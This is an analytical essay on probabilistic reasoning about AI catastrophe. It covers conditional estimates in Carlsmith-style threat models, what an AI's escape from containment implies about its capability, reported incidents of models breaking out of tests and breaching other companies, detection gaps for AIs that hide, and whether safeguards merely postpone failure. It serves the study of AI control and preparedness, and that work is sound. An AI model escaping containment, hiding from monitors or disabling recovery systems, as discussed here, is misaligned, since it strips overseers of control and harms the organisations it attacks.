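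Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

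A commenter on the exchange thought Kaufman had probably still not conditioned enough. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case, somebody would also be more likely to develop revival technology. Adjusting each of Kaufman's roughly 30 probabilities for every explanation of the earlier successes would be daunting.

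### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, such systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

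| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People are able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
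| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%.

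Carlsmith meant every figure to be conditional, and his explanations show that he tried to make them so. On the fourth step, for instance, he says the probability rises a lot if the second and third are true, because people are then probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. He also lists three possible biases, similar to Yudkowsky's three parts.

Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, so he calls his 5% a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. To check his estimate, he redid the calculation with three steps. He gave 65% to people being able to build the systems, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the deployed systems causing a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. The six-step version implies 32% and 25% for the last two, so the versions agree quite well. But this is only a weak check,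 because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent and says he was already used to thinking in six steps.

He doesn't think the answer is to stop breaking claims into parts. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires.

### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's reply

Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as Yudkowsky does, thought the 5% far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he worries that the figure depends largely on the number of steps. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps lead to 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. This is a reason to suspect the 5% but hardly proof, since Carlsmith's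 estimates for the steps range from 40% to 95% and he argues for each.

Soares's more important argument is that if the first couple of surprising steps have happened, some underlying force probably caused them and will probably cause the later ones too. The probability of each later step, given the earlier ones, should then be so close to one that splitting the story into more steps can't lower the overall probability much.

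He also tried the method on himself. With Carlsmith's three steps, his rough figures of 85%, 95% and 95% gave a 77% chance of catastrophe, but with all six steps his figures gave 69%. He took this as a sign that the fallacy had affected him too. But he chose the six figures to the nearest 5%, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do need many separate conditions. His example is the claim that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who multiplies small, nearly independent probabilities here will be about right. Where the steps do share a cause, he wants that cause to become a premise of its own. In Trump's case, we would ask how likely he was to be a really effective campaigner, written E:

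P(Trump wins) = P(E) × P(Trump wins | E) + P(not E) × P(Trump wins | not E)

This is the two-worlds calculation again. For AI, Carlsmith suggests that the shared cause might be very fast progress, or a general inability of governments and companies to deal with such problems. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon the systems arrive or how well people respond. But he notes that a forecaster's beliefs can also connect the steps. If Yudkowsky's picture of AI predicts all of them, seeing the first few come true is a reason to trust that picture about the others, even if the steps have no causal connection.

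One of Carlsmith's own figures may have needed this correction. Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably not be far from being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering changing his fifth step to reflect a closer connection with the fourth. Raising the fifth step's probability from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

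They also disagreed about which side should have to list its requirements. Soares made up a list of requirements for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment, and a competent, safety-minded research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that we might well survive without all three. This is Yudkowsky's point about other routes, applied to an argument for high risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a complaint related to Soares's. It says that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias people towards low estimates.

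### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The paper treats these as four layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

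They combine the layers with the chain rule, so their formula handles dependence correctly. The table gives their examples.

| Forecaster | Scientific barriers succeed | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
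| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

All these success rates are conditional on the failure of the layers to their left. The formula is correct, but it doesn't supply these rates, and Cappelen and colleagues say little about how far each failure should lower our confidence in the next layer. They compare the layers to four coins, each with its own bias, where humanity tosses the next coin only if the previous one landed tails. If we know the biases, a run of tails shouldn't change our confidence in the next coin. For AI we don't know them, and whatever made one layer fail may also have weakened the others.

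Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. This person expects each layer, taken alone, to work half the time, just as the moderate optimist does. But the chance of destruction is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%, compared with the moderate optimist's 6.25%. By the time three layers have failed, the pessimist is almost certainly right, and the fourth layer has a 90% chance of failing.

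The last two layers, alignment and oversight, are also linked. Cappelen and colleagues argue that competition between humans and AI for resources and control makes alignment harder, and they acknowledge that the same conflict would make AI systems harder to oversee. So anyone estimating how well oversight would work after alignment has failed should picture systems already in conflict with their overseers.

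Leonard Dung raised the separate problem that humanity might survive in some way that isn't on the list, for instance because aligned AI systems hold the others in check. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas listing the steps to one kind of disaster, as Carlsmith does, gives a lower bound.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. A reason that isn't on the list could come up, but probably won't. The comparison seems too favourable to their method, because most people have seen many friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation deal with extremely powerful AI. In any case, neither kind of list gives a true bound if its conditional probabilities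 are wrong.

### The 2026 exchange over Bentham's Bulldog

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. This came from five ways in which it might not happen:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough
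- a 70% chance that other methods do so if ordinary training fails
- a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down
- a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

The blogger knew of the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each probability was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Once Trump had passed three stages, he was very likely to pass the rest, but the blogger did not think early failures of safeguards made later ones nearly certain, because other methods might well work even if ordinary training failed.

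Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in 2026 that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objected particularly to the blogger's advice to take "the outside view on each step", which means judging from general experience rather than the details of the case. He imagines someone estimating the chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The person knows nothing special about 2093, so a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable for that year, and for every other year too. Multiplying the hundred estimates gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of doom. Giving modest-looking numbers to many stages can therefore make a risk look very high as well as very low.

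Harms also said that the list leaves out routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that obeys them, or humans gradually losing their influence as AI outcompetes them. The blogger had counted misuse separately, at 8%. The 2.6% therefore covers only one kind of disaster.

The two 70% figures illustrate how much the conditioning could matter. Suppose alignment has a two-thirds chance of being easy and a one-third chance of being hard. Ordinary training and the other methods each have a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard, so each has a 70% chance of working overall. But if ordinary training has failed, there is an 89% chance that alignment is hard, and the other methods have only a 28% chance of working. Replacing the second 70% with 28% raises the total from 2.6% to 6.2%.

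The blogger may not have made this mistake. The second 70% may have been conditional on ordinary training failing, in which case the blogger should probably have given the other methods more than 70% before learning of the failure. A failure might also lead companies to put far more effort into the alternatives. But when someone gives a method the same probability as one that has just failed, it is fair to ask which of these explanations applies.

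### When is the charge fair?

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive stages is not a fallacy in itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people switch between claiming that multiplying stages is wrong and claiming that somebody has made one of the particular mistakes Yudkowsky describes. A critic could use the first claim to dismiss any low estimate reached in several stages without finding a mistake in it.

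For example, a commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* dismissed Carlsmith's 5% as a product of the fallacy, and wrongly said that it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. It's reasonable to think that 80% is still too low, but calling the estimate a product of the fallacy doesn't show that.

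Low estimates also aren't suspicious just for being low. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms's reply on the forum LessWrong, defended the 2.6% estimate as close to the 5% median in a large survey of AI experts. This comparison is a good reply to the complaint that the figure is extreme, but not to the complaint about the conditioning, because many of the experts may have made the same mistake.

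People may not do better without stages, either. Someone who guesses the final probability directly may overlook how many things have to go right or wrong. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project regularly broke questions down into stages. The evidence on either side is mostly anecdotal, so a critic of a particular estimate should say which conditional probability is wrong, or which route is missing, and roughly how much difference it makes.

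### Estimating a step after the earlier ones have happened

In the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument, AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity. Suppose a forecaster has accepted the first three steps and gives the fifth a probability of 40% without thinking about the fourth. How should that probability change once the fourth has happened?

The forecaster should begin by asking why somebody deployed dangerous systems and why those who could have stopped the deployment did not do so in time. The simplest way to use the answer is to describe two or more kinds of world that differ in how likely such a failure is. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be good or bad at dealing with AI. If they are bad, the fourth step has a probability of 90% and the fifth 65%. If they are good, the probabilities are 40% and 15%. The average is 65% for the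 fourth step, as in Carlsmith's table, and 40% for the fifth.

The damage is 2.25 times as likely if institutions are bad, so after it has happened, the probability that they are bad is 69%. The fifth step then has a probability of 0.69 × 65% + 0.31 × 15%, or about 50%. With the rest of Carlsmith's figures unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. The correction is much smaller than in the five-step example because these two worlds differ less and the forecaster has applied them to only two steps.

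If a trillion dollars of damage happens, it will happen for reasons, and those reasons will still be there at the next step. A threat model therefore shouldn't estimate the next step by imagining today's world with the damage simply added, which would be like setting a barometer by hand and then using it to predict the weather. The same applies to a step in which an AI escapes.

The forecaster should then consider how the world would respond to the damage. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently frightening failure could lead to research bans and close international cooperation, citing the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares, by contrast, cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes as a 10-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks that the world will largely ignore. Whichever is right, the probabilities of 65% and 15% should already account for this response.

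For a longer chain, it is easier to multiply all the steps within each kind of world and average the results at the end, weighted by the probability of each world at the start. Several checks can then catch mistakes:

- For each step, write down the probability both with and without the earlier steps. If the two are equal, there should be a reason why the earlier steps are irrelevant.
- Estimate two neighbouring steps as one event, preferably before looking at their product. If the answers differ much, at least one of the estimates needs another look.
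- For each step, ask whether the disaster could happen without it, and add the probability of any such route.
- Do the same for survival, listing what it would require, and see whether the two totals add up to 100%.

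## What should we assume about an AI that has escaped?

In many threat models, an AI escapes and people then try to regain control of it. Their chances depend on what kind of AI escaped, and the escape itself is evidence about that. Capable AIs get past barriers more often than ordinary ones, so an escaped AI is probably more capable than the average AI. The escape is weaker evidence of capability if somebody left the barrier open, because an ordinary AI could have got out too.

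### Two causes for one escape

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's containment is weak, and a 10% chance that the AI inside is highly capable. The two are independent, and the chance of an escape depends on both.

| Containment | AI | Probability of this combination | Chance of escape | Probability of the combination and an escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Capable | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
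| Weak | Ordinary | 4.5% | 5% | 0.225% |
| Strong | Capable | 9.5% | 2% | 0.19% |
| Strong | Ordinary | 85.5% | 0.01% | 0.009% |

The last column adds up to a 0.674% chance of an escape, or about 1 in 148. Cases with weak containment contribute 0.475 percentage points of that total, so after an escape there is a 71% chance that the containment was weak. Cases with a capable AI contribute 0.44 points, so there is a 65% chance that the escaped AI is capable.

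Suppose investigators find that the containment was weak. Only the first two rows remain, and the probability that the AI is capable falls from 65% to 53%. Statisticians call this explaining away. The two causes were independent beforehand, but once we know the AI escaped, evidence for one makes the other less likely. If the investigators instead find that the containment was strong, the probability that the AI is capable rises to 96%, because an ordinary one would hardly ever have got out.

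The weak containment explains away only part of the evidence. The probability that the AI is capable is still 53%, more than five times the original 10%, because capable AIs get out of weak containment ten times as often as ordinary ones. If ordinary AIs got out of weak containment half the time, as capable ones do, an escape would raise the probability of a capable AI only to 16%, and learning that the containment was weak would bring it back to 10%.

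Learning that the containment was weak can also raise the probability that the escaped AI is capable. Suppose strong containment fails mostly through accidents, such as a technician copying the AI onto the wrong computer, so that ordinary AIs escape it 1% of the time and capable ones still 2%. An escape would then raise the probability that the AI is capable to 29%, and learning that the containment was weak would raise it further, to 53%. The direction of the change depends on whether being capable increases an AI's chance of escape by a larger factor under strong containment or under weak containment. In the original example, it makes escape 200 times as likely under strong containment and ten times as likely under weak containment.

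Both kinds of case have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got out of tests and breached three organisations. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) classifies the OpenAI case as models exploiting the containment and the Anthropic case as people setting up the tests wrongly.

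If that is right, escaping is weaker evidence of ability in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. What the models did next is separate evidence, since a faulty test setup doesn't explain a breach of somebody else's systems. The starting probabilities also differ from the example. OpenAI was testing these models' ability to exploit vulnerable software, so it presumably already thought they might be good at it.

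### What a recovery plan is worth

Suppose the company also has a plan for regaining control, which works 95% of the time against an ordinary AI and 40% of the time against a capable one. Averaged over all the AIs the company might have, it works 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% of the time, or about 90%. But the company will use the plan only after an escape, when there is a 65% chance that the AI is capable. The plan then works about 59% of the time.

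| What people know | Probability that the AI is capable | Chance that the plan works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has happened | 10% | 90% |
| An AI has escaped | 65% | 59% |
| An AI has escaped from weak containment | 53% | 66% |
| An AI has escaped from strong containment | 96% | 42% |

A safety case that multiplied the 0.674% chance of an escape by the plan's average failure rate of 10.5% would put the risk of an escape without recovery at 0.07%. The right figure is 0.28%, about four times as high, because the plan's failure rate has to be conditional on the escape, like any later step in a chain. (Weak containment may also be a sign of a careless developer, whose recovery plan is probably worse too.)

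The difference can change which plan a company should choose. Suppose one plan works 99% of the time against ordinary AIs and 40% against capable ones, while another works 85% of the time against ordinary AIs and 60% against capable ones. In drills with a random selection of the company's AIs, the first would work 93% of the time and the second 82.5%. After a real escape, the first would work 60% of the time and the second 69%. The company should therefore drill mostly with its most capable AIs, or at least report their results separately.

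These figures depend on containment and capability being independent, but a sensible company would put its most capable AIs in its best containment. If 99% of capable AIs were in strong containment instead of 95%, an escaped AI would be capable just over half the time, and the plan would work 67% of the time, up from 59% but still well below 90%.

### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 shows how the event that makes a backup necessary can also disable it. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the pumps need electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators are supposed to take over.

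INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), from an American nuclear industry body, describes the state of the plant unit by unit. The six reactors had 13 emergency diesel generators, 12 of them in working order. At 14:46 on 11 March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off all outside power, and the generators started automatically. The first of seven tsunami waves arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. The highest reached 14 to 15 metres, while the plant's design allowed for 5.7. By 15:41 units 1 to 4 had lost all alternating-current power, and only one of the 12 generators, at unit 6, was still supplying electricity.

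If each generator had an independent 1% chance of failing, 11 or more of the 12 would fail together less than once in a hundred billion billion earthquakes. But the earthquake that took out the grid also caused the tsunami, and the water reached the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. Most power cuts don't involve a tsunami, so the generators' average reliability over all power cuts was a poor guide to how they would perform in this one.

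Unlike most of the others, the surviving generator was air-cooled and stood above the flood level, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Workers later connected it to unit 5, so it kept two reactors cool. A thirteenth generator in working order would have helped only if it had been similarly well placed.

The rest of the emergency plan had the same problem. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, so their control rooms had no lighting or working instruments. The operators read the emergency procedures by flashlight and found that the procedures were written for working instruments and did not cover the loss of all power. An emergency centre about five kilometres away was supposed to coordinate the response, but damaged roads and traffic kept it from ever being fully staffed, and nearly all its telecommunications were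 out. Three days into the accident, radiation forced its staff to leave.

Planning was still useful. The generators worked after the earthquake, and one kept working after the tsunami. But whoever wrote the procedures should have asked what else would probably be broken when people needed them. For an AI recovery plan, that includes the company's networks, its monitoring and the computers that store the plan. An escaped AI may also be worse than a flood in one respect, because it could seek out the backup.

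### Do published plans assume a typical AI?

In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues profile an AI agent that escapes its developer and accumulates resources. They assume its capabilities are somewhat beyond what current systems have fully demonstrated, so they don't treat it as a typical AI of today. They also let its ability to hide vary.

Bollinger and colleagues count theft of the model as one way an agent might escape. If thieves took the AI, their skill explains the escape, and the AI need not be unusually capable. It would be better to profile stolen AIs separately from those that escaped on their own, because theft is much weaker evidence of an AI's ability.

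In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers several kinds of AI rather than assuming one. He places systems that work against human control on a grid according to how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves in important infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" scores low on both and a "rogue AI" high on both. A capable system that has just escaped still depends, for a brief period, on computers that people can identify. A swarm of simpler agents is hard to remove because there are so many copies.

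The responses range from isolating particular systems to shutting down power grids, and Gruetzemacher wants them to be in proportion to the incident. But responders may not know at first which kind of case they face. If they begin with the mildest measures until they learn more, they are treating the AI as ordinary, which in the worked example is wrong 65% of the time. The delay would do the most harm with a capable system that has just escaped, since it will soon be harder to find. Shutting down networks for every nuisance, though, would do a lot of needless damage. Quickly checking whether the containment was weak would help responders choose. Gruetzemacher also warns that the middle level of response works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated AI may not.

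His definition of loss of control, borrowed from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible, so it already selects for escapes in which recovery is hard. In the example, if we count only escapes in which the recovery plan failed, 96% of the AIs are capable. It is therefore reasonable to assume a very capable AI when planning for loss of control in this sense, but too pessimistic to assume one for escapes in general.

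In four exercises in 2025, the research organisation RAND started from an even more extreme case (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the story, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems around the world.

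Many participants thought an effective response might then be nearly impossible, and that the systems they would need might already be compromised. They wanted secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure, much the same things Fukushima lacked. But capable agents and a failed early response were premises of the scenario. The exercise is therefore good evidence about what a government would lack in that situation, but it can't show how an average escape would go. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that shutting down a released system could be extraordinarily difficult, but this warning has the same limit because it concerns a catastrophically dangerous system that can copy itself and adapt.

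The first half of the exercise may be more useful for planning. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI was, they wanted China's help in containing it. Explaining away applies here too, because evidence of a foreign government's involvement would make a rogue AI less likely. While the cause was unknown, participants looked for measures that made sense whatever it was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

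### The first escape anyone notices

We have assumed so far that people know about the escape. If capable AIs are better at hiding, the escapes people detect will involve weaker AIs than the escapes they miss. Bollinger and colleagues similarly expect that early cases may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer.

Suppose people detect 90% of escapes by ordinary AIs and 30% of escapes by capable ones. In the example, 65% of all escaped AIs are capable, so capable AIs make up only 39% of the detected escapes but 93% of the undetected ones. If escapes continue in these proportions until someone detects one, there is a 28% chance that the first AI to escape is capable but the first one detected is ordinary. The chance of the reverse is about 1%. There is also a 47% chance that at least one capable AI escapes unnoticed before the first detection.

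The recovery plan would also look better than it is. It would work in 74% of detected escapes, but people can't use it on an escape they don't know about, so they would recover only 37% of all escaped AIs. Only about a fifth of the recovered AIs would be capable. A company with a good record of recoveries should therefore not expect to do as well against an AI that hides.

The OpenAI incident shows how long detection can take. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), outside investigators found that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the models' activity, the first in late May. On 23 June, after those early signs but before the disclosure in July, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real incident on which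 to test their methods.

Anthropic found its three incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, as Torres (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Models Broke Containment, Hit 3 Companies*. Such searches are worth doing because one detected escape is evidence that there may have been others, but they won't find an AI that left nothing in the records.

Warning systems can also miss the most capable AIs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators for organisations to watch, including deception, but an AI that is bad at deceiving people will set off this indicator more readily than one that is good at it. Bollinger and colleagues also describe a British project that searched 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of scheming. The behaviour in these cases was visible in conversations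 that users chose to share, so the cases are better evidence that such behaviour exists than of how capable the worst offenders are.

The first detected escape might not involve a weaker AI than the first actual one. AIs are becoming more capable, so the escape that people detect may involve a stronger AI than an earlier one they missed. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, which compares several fictional scenarios, was written to prepare a timeline of this kind, in which weak AIs begin copying themselves without control in mid-2026 and a far stronger one escapes openly in October 2027.

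A capable AI may also be easier to notice because it does more damage. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be much easier to detect than lesser ones. If people noticed 95% of escapes by capable AIs and only half of those by ordinary ones, 78% of the escaped AIs they noticed would be capable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the AI does something conspicuous. By the time it does, it may be too late for the plan to work as intended. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

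## Can safeguards make things worse by postponing failure?

Losing control of a capable AI is worse than losing control of a weak one. If safeguards only delay the loss of control, the AI will be stronger when it happens, and an earlier failure might have been better. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this into an argument against making AI safer. They present it as apparently sound reasoning with a highly implausible conclusion, and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

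### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones falling from four feet but could die falling from higher up, so they say it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

Their argument about AI has the same form:

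1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we have safeguards than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

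The argument implies that we shouldn't have safeguards. It allows for luck, since a climber who falls from high up might land on pillows and one who falls from lower down might land on spikes, but it assumes that failure is certain.

The argument applies to only some kinds of safety measures. Locking your door doesn't make burglars more dangerous, but safeguards on AI may lead to more powerful AI, and not only by buying time for progress. For example, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, note that training on people's ratings has arguably been crucial to making AI useful enough to sell.

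### Expected harm and harm given failure

If we count no failure as no harm, then:

expected harm = P(failure) × average harm given failure

Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of failure from 50% to 10% but raises the harm given failure from 10 units to 20. Expected harm falls from 5 units to 2, but someone who examined only the failures would think the safeguard had made things twice as bad.

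The first premise of the argument sets the probability of failure to 1 with or without the safeguard. Expected harm then equals harm given failure, and the safeguard raises it from 10 to 20. This is correct if failure is certain. Otherwise, the argument conditions on the outcome that the safeguard might have prevented and omits all the cases in which the safeguard worked.

The argument can work even if the probability of failure is below 1. A safeguard lowers expected harm only if it reduces the probability of failure by a larger factor than it increases the harm from a failure. If it cuts the probability from 50% to 10%, it lowers expected harm unless it makes failures at least five times as bad. If it cuts the probability only from 99% to 98%, making failures just over 1% worse is enough to cancel the benefit. The argument should therefore worry anyone who thinks that failure is almost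 inevitable whatever we do.

Average harm given failure can also rise when a safeguard makes no failure worse. Suppose half of all failures would cause 1 unit of harm and half would cause 19, for an average of 10. A safeguard that stops all the mild failures and none of the severe ones raises the average to 19, even though it has only prevented harm.

### Does a lower failure rate only move the date?

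Cappelen and colleagues have a good reply. They say that drastically cutting the number of disasters isn't enough, because AI will grow more powerful during the longer wait for the next one. On this view, the 10% in the example is only the chance of a failure within some limited period, and it will rise to 100% given enough time.

This is correct if the chance of failure is the same every year. With a yearly chance r:

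P(failure within n years) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If the probability of failure each year is r, the probability of at least one failure within n years approaches 1 as n grows, however small r is. Cutting r from 10% to 1% extends the average wait for the first failure from 10 years to 100. If a failure in the first year would cause 1 unit of harm, and each year of delay adds 1 unit, the same cut raises the expected harm from the first failure from 10 units to 100.

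The result is different if the yearly chance keeps falling. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the chance of a failure in each year, given that none has happened before. The chance of never having a failure is:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × ...

If every yearly chance is below 1, this product stays above zero exactly when r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ... adds up to a finite number. So the yearly chance has to fall toward zero fast enough to keep that sum finite.

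| Yearly chance of failure | Failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) | 26% | 41% | 53% | 100% |
| 10% at first, then a fifth lower each year (10%, 8%, 6.4%, ...) | 37% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

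In the last row, the yearly chances of failure add up to 0.5, and there is a 60% chance that failure never happens. Failures that do happen come after 4.4 years on average, because most of the risk is in the first few years. If harm grows by 1 each year, expected harm is about 1.8, compared with 10 if the yearly chance had stayed at 10%. Here the safeguards make failure less likely and the average failure less harmful, so the first and third premises are both false.

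But if the harm from each failure grew by more than 25% a year while the failure rate fell by a fifth a year, each year would add more expected harm than the one before. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would not apply if safeguards improved faster than the danger grew, a hope they call "Optimistic Optimism".

Harm may also have a maximum. If a climber is already high enough that a fall would kill her, falling from higher up would be no worse, so past that height the argument no longer counts against chalk. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, since an AI could torture people instead of killing them.

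Even with a constant failure rate, whether a safeguard reduces expected harm depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the danger ends after 20 years because people have found a permanent solution or stopped building such systems. If harm again grows by 1 each year, the expected harm is 6.4 with a 10% yearly chance of failure and 1.9 with a 1% chance. If the danger lasts 100 years, the expected harm is 10 with a 10% chance and 27 with a 1% chance. A safeguard that cuts the chance from 10% to 1% therefore reduces expected harm if the danger lasts less than about 50 years. *AI Survival Stories* uses a much longer horizon of a few thousand years.

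### Can safeguards improve fast enough?

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt, one of which they call bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a device for cutting the power, and this limits how reliable the safeguard can be. If this keeps the yearly chance of failure above some fixed minimum, failure is eventually certain, but it may take a very long time. Over 3,000 years, the chance of at least one failure is 95% if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, 26% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 3% if it is 1 in 100,000. Cappelen and colleagues don't say how low the minimum might be.

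Another obstacle is the perfection barrier. Safety requires a precision that damage doesn't, and each gain in precision is harder than the last. In darts, for example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as long as the one before, the rate falls as in the third row of the table, and a failure is eventually certain. But the total chance of a failure would take about five billion years to reach 90%.

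There is some evidence for the perfection barrier in conventional software. Developers repaired the command and control system mentioned earlier after every failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew much more slowly than the total testing time. That is slower progress than in the third row, and if that trend continued, failures would never stop. However, repairing one fault at a time is a slow way to make a system safe. A better design or a new training method might remove many faults at once.

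The remaining obstacle is equilibrium fluctuation. Suppose AI helps improve safeguards as fast as it becomes more dangerous. Random ups and downs will still put danger ahead at times, and Cappelen and colleagues think one such period could be enough for a catastrophe. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where a temporary reversal leads to disaster even if Superman is usually ahead.

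Fluctuations make failure certain if neither safety nor danger gains ground on average, but not if safety does. Suppose safety starts five steps ahead and its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If growing and shrinking are equally likely, danger is certain to catch up eventually. If the lead grows in 60% of years, the chance that danger ever catches up is (0.4/0.6)^5, or about 13%.

### Softening the fall

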